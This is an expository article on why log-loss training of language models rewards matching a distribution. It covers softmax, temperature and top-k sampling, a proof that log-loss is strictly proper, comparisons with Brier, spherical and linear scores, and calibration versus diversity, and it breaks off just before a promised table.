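# Proper scoring rules and output diversity: why log-loss training rewards matching a distribution over giving one best answer

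## Language models as forecasters: the background

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every piece of text that could come next, much as a weather service forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Statisticians grade probability forecasts with scoring rules, functions that take a forecast and the outcome that followed and return a number. Developers train language models on one of these rules, log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so lower scores are better. Log-loss is *strictly proper*, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when the forecast equals the true distribution.

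A chatbot may give different answers when asked the same question five times. This could be a defect, or it could be what training on log-loss should produce. To decide which, we need to distinguish the *forecast*, the whole probability distribution that the model outputs, from the *sampled answer*, one token or text drawn at random from that distribution.

### From a forecast to a text

Language models work on tokens, chunks of text that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Barolo (2026) puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers who use these models. In Barolo's example, a model given the words "The study found that" might assign a probability of 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the remainder spread thinly over thousands of other tokens. As one would expect, no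 continuation is close to certain.

To produce the probabilities, a neural network first computes a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so that every probability is positive and they add up to 1. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the network gives "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

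Those four numbers are the forecast, and no next word has been chosen yet. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a paper on copyright and generative AI, defines the model as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and treats choosing the next token as a separate sampling procedure.

The simplest such procedure is random sampling, which picks each token with the probability the network gave it, so it picks "all" 44% of the time, "the" 33% of the time, and so on. The program appends the chosen token to the text, the network computes a new forecast for the longer text, and the program samples again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. Jurafsky and Martin trace the idea of sampling text this way to Shannon in 1948 and to Miller and Selfridge in 1950.

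A language model outputs one next-token distribution at a time, but because each distribution depends on all the preceding text, together they determine a forecast over whole answers. Jurafsky and Martin use the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species* as an example. The probability of the answer "Charles Darwin" is the probability of "Charles" given the question, multiplied by the probability of "Darwin" given the question and "Charles".

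### Greedy decoding and temperature

Random sampling is one way to turn a forecast into text. Another is greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. This removes chance, so the same model with the same prompt produces the same text each time. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the text also tends to be generic and repetitive, and practitioners seldom use the method with large models.

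Greedy decoding picks the mode (the most probable option) of each next-token distribution, but the resulting text may not be the mode of the distribution over whole texts. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4, and that X has three equally likely continuations while Y has only one. Greedy decoding starts with X and produces a text with probability 0.2, although the text that starts with Y has probability 0.4.

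Between the two methods lies a dial. *Temperature* is a number by which the program divides every logit before the softmax step. Below 1 it sharpens the distribution, and above 1 it flattens it. For the four-word example, Jurafsky and Martin give these probabilities:

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
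| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, sampling uses the learned distribution unchanged, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) notes in its comparison of models at several temperatures. Any other temperature changes the distribution before sampling.

People adjust a model's forecast before sampling for two reasons. The first is that some tasks need more varied output than others. Barolo's rule of thumb is a temperature of 0.3 to 0.7 for work that needs consistency, such as classifying documents, and 1.0 to 1.5 for exploring possibilities. The second is that odd tokens are individually improbable but so numerous that, as Jurafsky and Martin report, they come up often enough to yield weird sentences. Longer texts are more likely to contain them. If 1% of the probability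 at each step sat on tokens that make no sense, about 63% of 100-token texts would contain at least one. Two further methods cut off this tail of improbable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens up to a chosen share of the total probability.

### Where the forecast comes from

Jurafsky and Martin divide the training of a language model into three stages. In the first, pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, and at each position forecasts the next token by assigning a probability to every possible token. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that after "So long and thanks for" the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08. If the next word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44,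 or about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. The training program adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss. The network always makes its next forecast from the real text, whatever it predicted before, a practice called teacher forcing.

Pretraining scores a model's forecasts without sampling any tokens from it. In Jurafsky and Martin's formula, the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the true token. Barolo's guide makes the easy mistake of describing the loss as a comparison between a sampled token and the correct one. Sampling happens later, when someone uses the model to generate text.

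The first stage produces a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text. When given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as some web pages do. *Post-training*, which covers the other two stages, turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers continue training with the same loss on a collection of instructions and good responses. In the last stage, alignment, people compare two possible continuations of the same text and mark which one they accept and which they reject, and further training makes the accepted kind more likely. The best-known form of alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward to these preferences and then train the model to increase that reward.

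Instruction tuning changes the training texts but keeps log-loss, so the model still learns to match a distribution, now that of the responses in the instruction-tuning data. RLHF replaces log-loss with a reward, which makes matching the distribution of any body of text at most a side condition.

### A prompt with two continuations

Suppose a prompt continues with A in 70% of real texts and with B in the other 30%. A and B might be two names for a character in a story, two spellings of a word or two dates for a battle. For simplicity, assume each is a single token.

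The example is idealised. Most prompts longer than a few words appear at most once in the training text, so nobody could find the 70% by counting. The network has to estimate it from similar contexts. "The true distribution" here means the frequencies one would find with unlimited text from the same sources.

One natural view is that a good model should answer this prompt with A, because A is the likelier continuation and a person who had to bet on a single token would choose it. Decision theory seems to support this view, since an agent that maximises expected utility gains nothing by choosing at random between a better option and a worse one. Another natural view is that the model should say A 70% of the time. A model that always said A would imitate its training text poorly, because it would never produce B, which nearly a third of writers choose.

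Log-loss scores the probabilities a model assigns, not the answer sampled from them. Suppose the correct probabilities for a prompt are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and a model forecasts exactly that. How often it answers A still depends on the decoding method. The same network produces A every time with greedy decoding, about 84% of the time at temperature 0.5, 70% at temperature 1, and about 60% at temperature 2.

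### The argument in four premises

Still, there is a tempting argument that training on log-loss favours the second reply. Laid out in full, it has four premises:

1. Log-loss has its lowest expected value only when the forecast equals the true distribution.
2. Trained models come close to that optimum.
3. The spread of the true distribution is worth reproducing.
4. The outputs that people see are samples from the forecast, unaltered.

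Log-loss training rewards a language model for matching the distribution of real text, so its outputs show calibrated diversity. Sampled answers to the same prompt differ, as they should, and each appears about as often as it does in real text.

The last clause of the conclusion depends on premise 3. Premises 1, 2 and 4 are enough to predict that outputs will vary in the right proportions, but not to show that this variation is desirable. A critic who prefers the first reply can therefore accept the prediction and still lower the temperature.

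Premise 1 is mathematics. It has a short proof, and no observation of a language model could overturn it.

Premise 2 is empirical. A loss function can have its minimum at the true distribution without any training run reaching it, because the data, the network and the training time are all finite. The trouble with the tail is some evidence of a gap. If the forecast equalled the true distribution, sampling at temperature 1 would produce weird sentences exactly as often as people write them. Practitioners cut off the tail because weird sentences come up more often than that. *Reliability Under Randomness* likewise attributes the degenerate text that can appear at temperature 1 to an unreliable tail. Teacher forcing probably makes the problem worse, because pretraining supplies only contexts from real text, while in sampling a stray token becomes part of the context for the next forecast. None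 of this shows that the forecast is bad where it matters for the running example, since a model can be far off on tokens with a probability of one in a million and still be very close on a choice between 70% and 30%. How close it is has to be measured. For assistants, the premise needs separate support, because RLHF no longer trains the model toward the optimum that premise 1 describes.

Whether premise 3 holds depends on the model's purpose, so measurement can't settle it. Jurafsky and Martin use fill-in sentences to show what a model can learn from prediction. In one, "The room wasn't just big it was" is followed by "enormous". "Huge" or "vast" would also fit, and a program that helps novelists should offer all three. Another is "The square root of 4 is". Some real texts surely give the wrong answer, but a calculator should not err as often as they do. They include a third, "The professor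 said that he", as a warning that a model might learn from enough such sentences to associate professors only with male pronouns. A forecast that exactly matched the pronoun frequencies in the training text would have excellent log-loss but would reproduce this skew. The premise therefore holds for some prompts and fails for others. In the running example, it depends on whether A and B are two good names for a character or a right and a wrong date for a battle.

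Premise 4 is also empirical, but it concerns the software around the model and the settings people choose. For years it was false of much everyday use, since anyone who set a temperature of 0.2 was sampling from a sharpened distribution. Recently, some companies have stopped letting users change the temperature on some models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user posted an error message showing that a GPT-5 model rejects a temperature of 0.1 and accepts only the default of 1. Another thread there, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, except for GPT-5.2 when its reasoning effort is "none". The documentation for OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k.

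These second-hand accounts agree that users of these models can no longer sharpen the forecast, which supports premise 4 less than it seems to. Users cannot tell from a fixed setting whether the company truncates the distribution internally. These models have also all gone through post-training, so the forecast they sample from, whether or not the company alters it, is no longer the one that log-loss on ordinary text produced.

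## Why log-loss is lowest only at the true distribution

Forecasters who know how their forecasts are scored may hedge, reporting something they don't believe to get a better score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described this problem at the US Weather Bureau. Working out how a forecast will affect one's score is often easier than analysing the weather. Brier proposed a scoring formula for probability forecasts that gives forecasters no reason to hedge. Log-loss also has this property, and premise 1 depends on it.

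### Proper and strictly proper scores

Here *q* is the forecast and *p* is the true distribution, so *q*(A) is the probability the forecast gives to outcome A and *p*(A) is how often A occurs. The score is a loss, so lower is better. The *expected loss* of a forecast is its average loss over all possible outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities.

A scoring rule is *proper* if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true distribution, whatever that distribution is. It is *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a higher expected loss. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the same definitions for rewards instead of losses, which only flips the sign. They credit the term to Winkler and Murphy (1968) and trace the general idea back at least to I. J. Good (1952).

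Propriety alone is a weak property because even a constant score is proper, as Border points out in *Convexity and incentive design*. A teacher who gives every forecast the same mark gives students no reason either to lie or to be honest. To conclude that training on a score pushes a model toward the true distribution, we need strict propriety.

### The proof

The expected log-loss of a forecast *q* is

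−Σ *p*(*x*) ln *q*(*x*),

where the sum runs over all outcomes *x*. Since ln *q*(*x*) equals ln *p*(*x*) minus ln [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)], the sum splits into two parts:

expected log-loss = −Σ *p*(*x*) ln *p*(*x*) + Σ *p*(*x*) ln [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)].

The first part is the *entropy* of *p*, which measures how spread out the true distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. It does not depend on *q*, so the forecast cannot change it. The second part is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from *p* to *q*, which is the extra expected loss from forecasting *q* when the truth is *p*.

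It remains to show that the KL divergence is zero at *q* = *p* and positive everywhere else. For every positive number *z*, ln *z* is at most *z* − 1, and the two are equal only at *z* = 1, where the straight line *z* − 1 touches the logarithm's curve. Put *z* = *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), multiply by *p*(*x*), and add up over the outcomes that can occur:

Σ *p*(*x*) ln [*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)] ≤ Σ *q*(*x*) − Σ *p*(*x*) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0.

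The left-hand side is minus the KL divergence, so the KL divergence is never negative. For it to be zero, *q*(*x*) must equal *p*(*x*) for every outcome that can occur. Those probabilities add up to 1, so *q* assigns zero probability to all other outcomes, and *q* and *p* are the same distribution. This result is known as Gibbs' inequality. According to Border, Good proved in 1951 that the logarithmic score is strictly proper.

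The proof concerns expected loss, while training lowers the average loss over a finite body of text. Gneiting and Raftery report that, for any strictly proper score, the parameters with the best average score approach the true ones as observations accumulate. The best-known case is maximum likelihood estimation, which is equivalent to minimising log-loss. The result assumes that some setting of the parameters produces the true distribution, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network trained on human writing.

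### The 70/30 prompt in numbers

In the running example, A follows the prompt in 70% of real texts and B in 30%. The table gives the expected log-loss of five forecasts in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Probability given to A | Expected log-loss | Excess over the entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.778 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

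If A's true probability is 0.7 and B's is 0.3, a model that raises its forecast for A from 0.7 to 0.9 increases its average loss by 0.154. Its loss falls from 0.357 to 0.105 when A comes next, but rises from 1.204 to 2.303 when B does. A comes next more than twice as often, but the rise is more than four times the fall. Shifting a small amount of probability from B to A lowers A's contribution to the average loss by 0.7/*q*(A) per unit shifted and raises B's by 0.3/*q*(B), where *q* is the model's forecast. Both rates are 1 when the forecast is correct, so the two effects cancel.

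Even the perfect forecast has a loss of 0.611, so we can learn little from a raw loss until we know the entropy of the prompt's continuations. On a prompt with only one possible continuation, a loss of 0.611 would mean the model gave that continuation a probability of just 0.54.

The excess is more informative because it limits how wrong the forecast can be. Haghtalab, Musco and Waggoner quantified this limit in *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning* (2019) using Pinsker's inequality, a standard result. The KL divergence is at least twice the square of the largest gap between the probabilities that *p* and *q* assign to any set of outcomes. If a model's excess on our prompt is 0.01 nats, its probability for A must be within about 0.07 of the truth, between 0.63 and 0.77. An average excess of 0.01 over many prompts is weaker evidence, since the model could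 still make large errors on a few of them.

### Accuracy and the linear score

Other scores behave differently on the same prompt. *Accuracy* is 1 if the forecast's most likely outcome occurs and 0 otherwise. The *linear score* is the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The next table shows both as losses, calculated as 1 minus the score, along with the Brier score.

| Probability given to A | Accuracy (error rate) | Linear loss | Brier score |
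|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.304 | 0.588 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Accuracy gives the same score to forecasts that put 0.7, 0.99 or 1 on A, because A is the mode in all three. Gneiting and Raftery classify it as proper but not strictly proper, though writers often call it improper. The true distribution does as well as any other forecast, but so does certainty in A. Training on accuracy alone would therefore neither reward nor penalize a model for keeping some probability on B.

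Unlike log-loss, the linear score rewards a forecaster for moving all the probability to A. Its expected loss is 0.7 − 0.4*q*(A), which keeps falling until *q*(A) reaches 1. An honest forecaster gets 0.42 and one who puts everything on A gets 0.30, so the score is improper. The linear score rewards a forecast by the probability it gave to the true answer, which is also the chance that an answer sampled from the forecast is right. Because this reward rises at the same rate however much probability A already has, the best strategy is always to put all the probability on the most likely answer. According to Gneiting and Raftery, meteorologists proposed a score in 1999 that closely resembles the linear one and is also improper.

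### The Brier score and its relatives

Brier's score is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and 1 if the outcome occurred or 0 if it did not. His own illustration uses the same numbers as our example. It rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and a forecaster who cannot tell the occasions apart does best by giving rain a probability of 0.3 every time, which scores 0.42. A forecast of 0.2 every time scores 0.44. Brier concluded that his formula encourages such a forecaster to report the long-run frequencies "instead of categorically forecasting the most frequent class on every occasion".

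Border finds Brier's argument hard to follow, and Brier does assert the key step as easy without showing it. But the step is easy. Multiplying out the squares gives

expected Brier score = 1 − Σ *p*(*x*)² + Σ [*q*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)]².

As with log-loss, the first part does not depend on the forecast, and the last part is a distance that is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The *spherical score* is also strictly proper. It is a reward equal to the probability given to the actual outcome divided by the square root of the sum of the squared forecast probabilities. This division fixes the problem with the linear score, because putting more probability on one outcome also raises the divisor.

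There are infinitely many strictly proper scores, which a graph can show for two outcomes, A and B. If expected loss is plotted against the true probability of A, each fixed forecast gives a straight line, because its expected loss is a weighted average of the loss if A occurs and the loss if B does. The lowest achievable loss at each point gives a curve. A score is strictly proper when this curve bends downward everywhere and each forecast's line touches it only where the true probability equals the forecast. For log-loss the curve is the entropy, and for the Brier score it is 2*p*(A)*p*(B). For accuracy it is two straight lines that meet at a peak. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.99 both give a line that runs along the whole of one side, so accuracy is not strictly proper. Any smooth curve that bends downward everywhere produces its own strictly proper score.

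This general result took about fifty years to reach its modern form. According to Border, McCarthy stated a version without proof in 1956. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) generalised it using convex analysis. That same year, Savage developed proper scores as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Others were then applying them in meteorology, economics and psychology, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Gneiting and Raftery's report, published as a journal article in 2007, gave a rigorous version of Savage's theorem and extended the characterisation to general outcome spaces.

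If a developer replaced log-loss with the Brier score, the ideal forecast for our prompt would still be 70/30, so the incentive to match a distribution does not come from the logarithm.

Strictly proper scores differ in how heavily they penalize each error. Suppose a road crew spreads salt whenever the probability of frost exceeds a threshold, which depends on the price of salt and the cost of an accident. If the forecast is 0.9 and the true probability is 0.7, the error changes the crew's decision only if the threshold lies between the two. Gneiting and Raftery present a 1989 theorem of Schervish which, under mild conditions, expresses any proper score for a yes-or-no event as a weighted sum of losses over such thresholds. Accuracy puts all the weight on a threshold of 0.5, and the Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Log-loss gives a threshold *t* the weight 1/[*t*(1 − *t*)], which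 is 4 at 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99. On Brier's original scale, his score has a weight of 4 throughout, so it penalizes errors near 0.5 about as much as log-loss does, but errors near 0 or 1 much less.

### What is peculiar to the logarithm

Log-loss depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Statisticians call such a score *local*. With two outcomes, every score is local in effect because one probability fixes the other, so an example needs at least three. One forecast gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Another gives them 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. If A occurs, both forecasts have a log-loss of 0.357, but their Brier scores are 0.18 and 0.135, because the Brier score also depends on how the forecast divided the remaining probability between B and C.

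Bernardo proved in 1979 that, under regularity conditions, the logarithm is the only proper local score, apart from rescaling it and adding terms that do not depend on the forecast. Suppose the loss is a smooth function *f* of the probability given to the actual outcome. If the true distribution *p* is the best forecast, then shifting a tiny amount of the forecast's probability from one outcome to another must not change the expected loss to first order. This requires *p*(*x*) times the slope of *f* at *p*(*x*) to be the same for every outcome *x*. With three or more outcomes, any two probabilities can vary independently, so *z* times the slope of *f* at *z* must be the same for all *z*. Only multiples of ln *z*, plus a constant, satisfy this.

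It is less clear whether locality is desirable. Bernardo held that only the probability placed very near the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery call this debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that reward near misses, so that 21 degrees counts as a better forecast than 30 when the outcome is 20. Log-loss on text gives no credit for near misses, so if the writer chose "enormous", the probability that the model put on "huge" does not improve its score. A model minimizes its expected loss only by dividing its probability among the synonyms in the proportions that writers use.

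Log-loss also has no upper limit. The Brier score never exceeds 2, while log-loss is infinite if a forecast gives zero probability to an outcome that then occurs. This is a problem for experimenters who pay people by log-loss. According to the blog Decision Science News, Winkler dealt with it in 1971 by treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when he imposed the penalty. This cap makes the rule slightly improper, since someone who thinks an outcome has a 1 in 2,000 chance can now gain by reporting zero. A language model never has an infinite loss, because softmax makes every probability positive, but its loss can still grow without bound. The truncated distribution used in top-k or top-p sampling does contain zeros, so its expected log-loss is infinite if writers ever use one of the dropped tokens.

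*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that shows how much this matters for rare outcomes. The target distribution covers 100 labels, with a probability of 0.901 for one label and 0.001 for each of the others. The table compares a forecast that matches the target with one that assigns probability 1 to the common label. The scores are rewards, so higher is better.

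| Score | Matching forecast | Certain forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −0.7778 | −∞ |
| Brier (as a reward) | 0.8119 | 0.8020 |
| Spherical | 0.9011 | 0.9010 |

The matching forecast does best under all three scores, as strict propriety requires. Under the spherical score, though, a model could ignore 99 of the 100 labels, which together make up about a tenth of all outcomes, and score almost as well. Only log-loss heavily penalizes dropping these rare labels, so the choice of score matters for varied output.

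Vovk (2015), in *The fundamental nature of the log loss function*, proved a related result about long sequences of yes-or-no predictions. A prediction algorithm that is optimal for a sequence under log-loss is also optimal under the Brier and spherical losses, but the reverse can fail. For example, suppose an event never happens, and a forecaster gives it a probability of 1/2 on the first day, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third, and so on. The squared errors add up to less than 0.65 however long this continues, while the log-losses add up to ln(*T* + 1) after *T* days. Compared with a forecaster who gave the event a probability of 0 from the start, this one is worse by a bounded amount under the Brier loss but by an amount that grows without limit under log-loss.

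### From one token to a whole text

Everything so far applies to a single token, while people read whole answers. As with "Charles Darwin", the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

−ln *q*(text) = the sum of the log-losses of its tokens.

A training program that adds up token losses is therefore computing the log-loss of the whole text. The proof above doesn't depend on what the outcomes are, so when they are whole texts, expected loss is lowest only when the model's distribution over them equals the true one.

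In the earlier example, X (0.6) had three equally likely continuations and Y (0.4) had one. The entropy of the first token is 0.673 nats. The entropy of the second token is 1.099 nats after X and zero after Y, for a weighted average of 0.659. The total, 1.332 nats, equals the entropy of the distribution over the four complete texts, which have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4.

KL divergence adds up in the same way, with each context weighted by how often it occurs in real text. Suppose a model forecasts the first token correctly but, after X, gives the three continuations 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Its excess loss there is 0.057, and since X occurs with probability 0.6, its excess loss on whole texts is 0.034. A context that never occurs in real text, such as one that a stray token can create, has zero weight, so the theorem doesn't constrain the forecast there.

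Locality matters most when the number of possible outcomes is very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. A Brier score over whole texts would require squaring the probability of every one, while log-loss requires only the probability of the text that someone actually wrote. Shao and colleagues give this as the main reason language model developers have used log-loss almost exclusively.

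### Other losses for language models

Strict propriety identifies the best possible forecast but does not settle which of two wrong forecasts is more useful, and a model with limited capacity will always be wrong somewhere. Haghtalab and colleagues illustrated this objection with a small experiment. They modelled the spelling of English words with character trigrams, in which each letter depends only on the two before it, and mixed 12% of French and German words into the data. A model this simple cannot fit both, and training on log-loss pushed it towards covering the foreign words, so it fitted common English words less well. The experiment also used the "log log loss" ln(ln(1/*q*)), which penalises small probabilities far more gently. A second model did worse than the first on log-loss (12.26 against 11.25) but slightly better on log log loss (2.18 against 2.22), and it fitted the common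 words better. The true distribution beat both models on both measures, with 7.45 and 1.91.

The log log loss is local, so by Bernardo's theorem it can't be proper in general. Haghtalab and colleagues make it proper by considering only forecasts that are *calibrated* to the target, meaning that the outcomes to which a forecast gives probability *t* have an average true probability of *t*. For our prompt, only two forecasts qualify, 70/30 and 50/50. Even the linear loss is lower for the true distribution, 70/30, at 0.42 against 0.50, because the restriction excludes certainty about A. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a large family of local losses becomes strictly proper under this restriction.

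This result depends heavily on the restriction to calibrated candidates, however. Someone has to exclude overconfident forecasts before the loss can choose among the rest, which log-loss doesn't require. Some losses in the family are also impractical. Even with calibrated candidates, the linear loss can need roughly as many samples as there are possible outcomes, which is infeasible for sentences. The log log loss needs far fewer.

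Shao and colleagues instead kept strict propriety and gave up locality. They applied the Brier and spherical scores to each token, which is feasible because softmax already computes the whole next-token distribution. The optimum is unchanged, because if every next-token forecast is correct, the distribution over texts is too. They trained translation and summarisation models from scratch with each score. The models trained with log-loss learned fastest and ended up best on all three datasets, followed by those trained with the spherical score and then those trained with the Brier score.

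Their tentative explanation is that log-loss has larger gradients early in training, and that they had borrowed training settings tuned for log-loss. Log-loss does have larger gradients when the correct token's probability is near zero. It pushes that token's logit up at close to full strength, while the push from the Brier score is proportional to the probability.

Fine-tuning gave a different result. Shao and colleagues took translation models already trained on log-loss and switched to a different score for the last part of training. They also used each score to instruction-tune LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, two openly available language models, on 52,000 examples. The table gives some of the results in BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation. Higher scores are better.

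| Model and direction | Log-loss | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, English–German | 27.61 | 28.01 | 28.07 |
| Translation model, English–French | 41.92 | 42.50 | 42.09 |
| LLaMA-7B, English–German | 25.42 | 29.15 | 29.07 |
| LLaMA-7B, Chinese–English | 13.17 | 17.75 | 17.95 |
| LLaMA-13B, English–German | 29.35 | 29.54 | 29.82 |
| LLaMA-13B, Chinese–English | 16.27 | 19.99 | 19.59 |

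On open-ended questions, the models tuned with the Brier and spherical scores did better overall, especially at extraction and reasoning, but the model tuned with log-loss did better at writing, role-play, and questions about science and engineering.

The BLEU gains do not show that the model matches the distribution of human translations more closely. Shao and colleagues produced the translations with beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial texts at each step to find a translation near the mode. BLEU then measures how much that one output overlaps with a reference. A model could therefore improve its score by ranking its best candidate higher, even if it got the proportions among the others wrong. Their comparison includes a 2023 loss that is improper by design and makes a model's distribution sharper than that of the data. This loss also raised English–German BLEU, to 27.80.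 On summarisation, it scored 40.15 on ROUGE-1, a similar overlap measure, while the Brier score reached 40.20.

Changes in the scores are a better test of the match. When Shao and colleagues fine-tuned the English–German model with the Brier or spherical score, both of those scores improved on held-out text while the logarithmic score got markedly worse. If the model had already matched the true distribution, neither score could have improved, because every strictly proper score is at its best there. The log-loss-trained model must therefore have been some distance from the optimum described in premise 1.

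## Calibration, sharpness and diversity told apart

A model can fall short of the log-loss optimum in two ways. It may be miscalibrated, for example by putting 90% on things that happen 70% of the time. Or it may be calibrated but fail to separate the prompts where answer A is nearly certain from those where A is rare, so that it gives A its overall frequency of 70% on every prompt.

### Three definitions

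A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events it gives a probability of *t* happen a fraction *t* of the time. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a page of teaching notes, uses the example of snow, which should fall on 90% of the days with a 90% forecast. With more than two outcomes, the whole distribution has to match. Following the definition that Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, gives, we collect all the occasions on which the forecast was 70% A, 20% B and 10% C, and check whether the three outcomes occurred in those proportions. For a language model, the occasions are prompts or positions in a text. (Haghtalab and colleagues applied the word to the outcomes of a single distribution. From here on it concerns many forecasts.)

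*Sharpness* is how concentrated the forecasts are. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, point out that it depends on the forecasts alone, while calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes. Entropy is a convenient measure of sharpness, with lower entropy meaning a sharper forecast.

*Diversity* is how much answers sampled for the same prompt differ from one another. A simple measure is the chance that two sampled answers differ, which equals 1 − Σ *q*(*x*)² when sampling uses the forecast *q* unchanged. For a 70/30 forecast this is 0.42. Greedy decoding lowers it to zero without changing the forecast, so diversity depends on the decoding method as well as the forecast. It also depends on length. If a model puts 99% on one token and 1% on another at every step, each forecast is very sharp, but only about one in 22,000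 pairs of sampled 500-token texts will be identical.

Predicting the digits of π illustrates the differences between calibration, sharpness and diversity. A program that computes π gives each correct digit a probability of 1. It is calibrated and perfectly sharp, and its sampled answers never vary. A forecaster that knows nothing about π and gives every digit a probability of 10% is also calibrated, since the ten digits come up about equally often, but two of its sampled answers differ 90% of the time. A third forecaster always gives 1 and 2 a probability of 50% each. Its answers also vary, but it is badly calibrated because each of those digits comes up only about a tenth of the time. A fourth, always certain that the digit is 7, is as sharp as the program but wrong about nine times out of ten.

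Researchers usually summarise calibration with the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) credits to Naeini and colleagues. A forecast's confidence is the probability it gives to its most likely answer. To compute the ECE, we sort the forecasts into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60, its confidence is 0.9 and it gets 48 right, an accuracy of 0.8. On the other 40, its confidence is 0.6 and it gets 24 right, an accuracy of 0.6. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

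ECE can miss miscalibration. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) criticises its dependence on the choice of bins. Suppose half of a model's forecasts have a confidence of 0.72 and an accuracy of 0.78, and the other half have a confidence of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.72. A single bin from 0.7 to 0.8 gives an ECE of zero because the errors cancel, while bins half as wide give 0.06.

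A more serious problem for anyone interested in diversity is that ECE measures calibration only for the top answer. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes this as a slightly weaker condition than calibration of the whole forecast. Suppose a model always forecasts 70% A, 30% B and 0% C, while the true frequencies are 70% A, 0% B and 30% C. Its ECE is zero, yet 30% of its sampled answers would be B, which no writer ever gives.

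### Splitting the expected score

A strictly proper score measures calibration together with something else, and a short calculation separates the two. Sort all prompts into groups that received the same forecast. In the group with forecast *q*, let *c* be the frequencies with which the outcomes actually occurred. The average log-loss in that group is the loss from forecasting *q* when the truth is *c*, which, as in the proof of propriety, is the entropy of *c* plus the KL divergence from *c* to *q*. Averaging over the groups gives

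expected log-loss = average KL divergence from *c* to *q* + average entropy of *c*.

The first term, *calibration*, is zero only if every forecast matches the frequencies in its group. The second term, *refinement*, is low when the groups separate prompts with different outcomes, and it stays the same if we relabel the groups with other probabilities.

Murphy published the best-known version, for the Brier score, in 1973. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, give a version for any proper score and a yes-or-no event. Bröcker, who learned of their result only while preparing his paper, extended it to any finite number of outcomes.

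*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) splits the refinement term further into two parts. One is the entropy that would remain even if the forecaster used everything in the prompt. The other is the available information that the forecaster lost by giving different prompts the same forecast.

Suppose there are two kinds of prompt. A follows the first kind, which makes up three quarters of prompts, 90% of the time, and the second kind 10% of the time. Overall, A follows 70% of the time, as in the running example. The table, adapted from an example by Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, lists the scores of five forecasters in nats. The last column is the chance that two answers sampled for the same prompt at a temperature of 1 differ.

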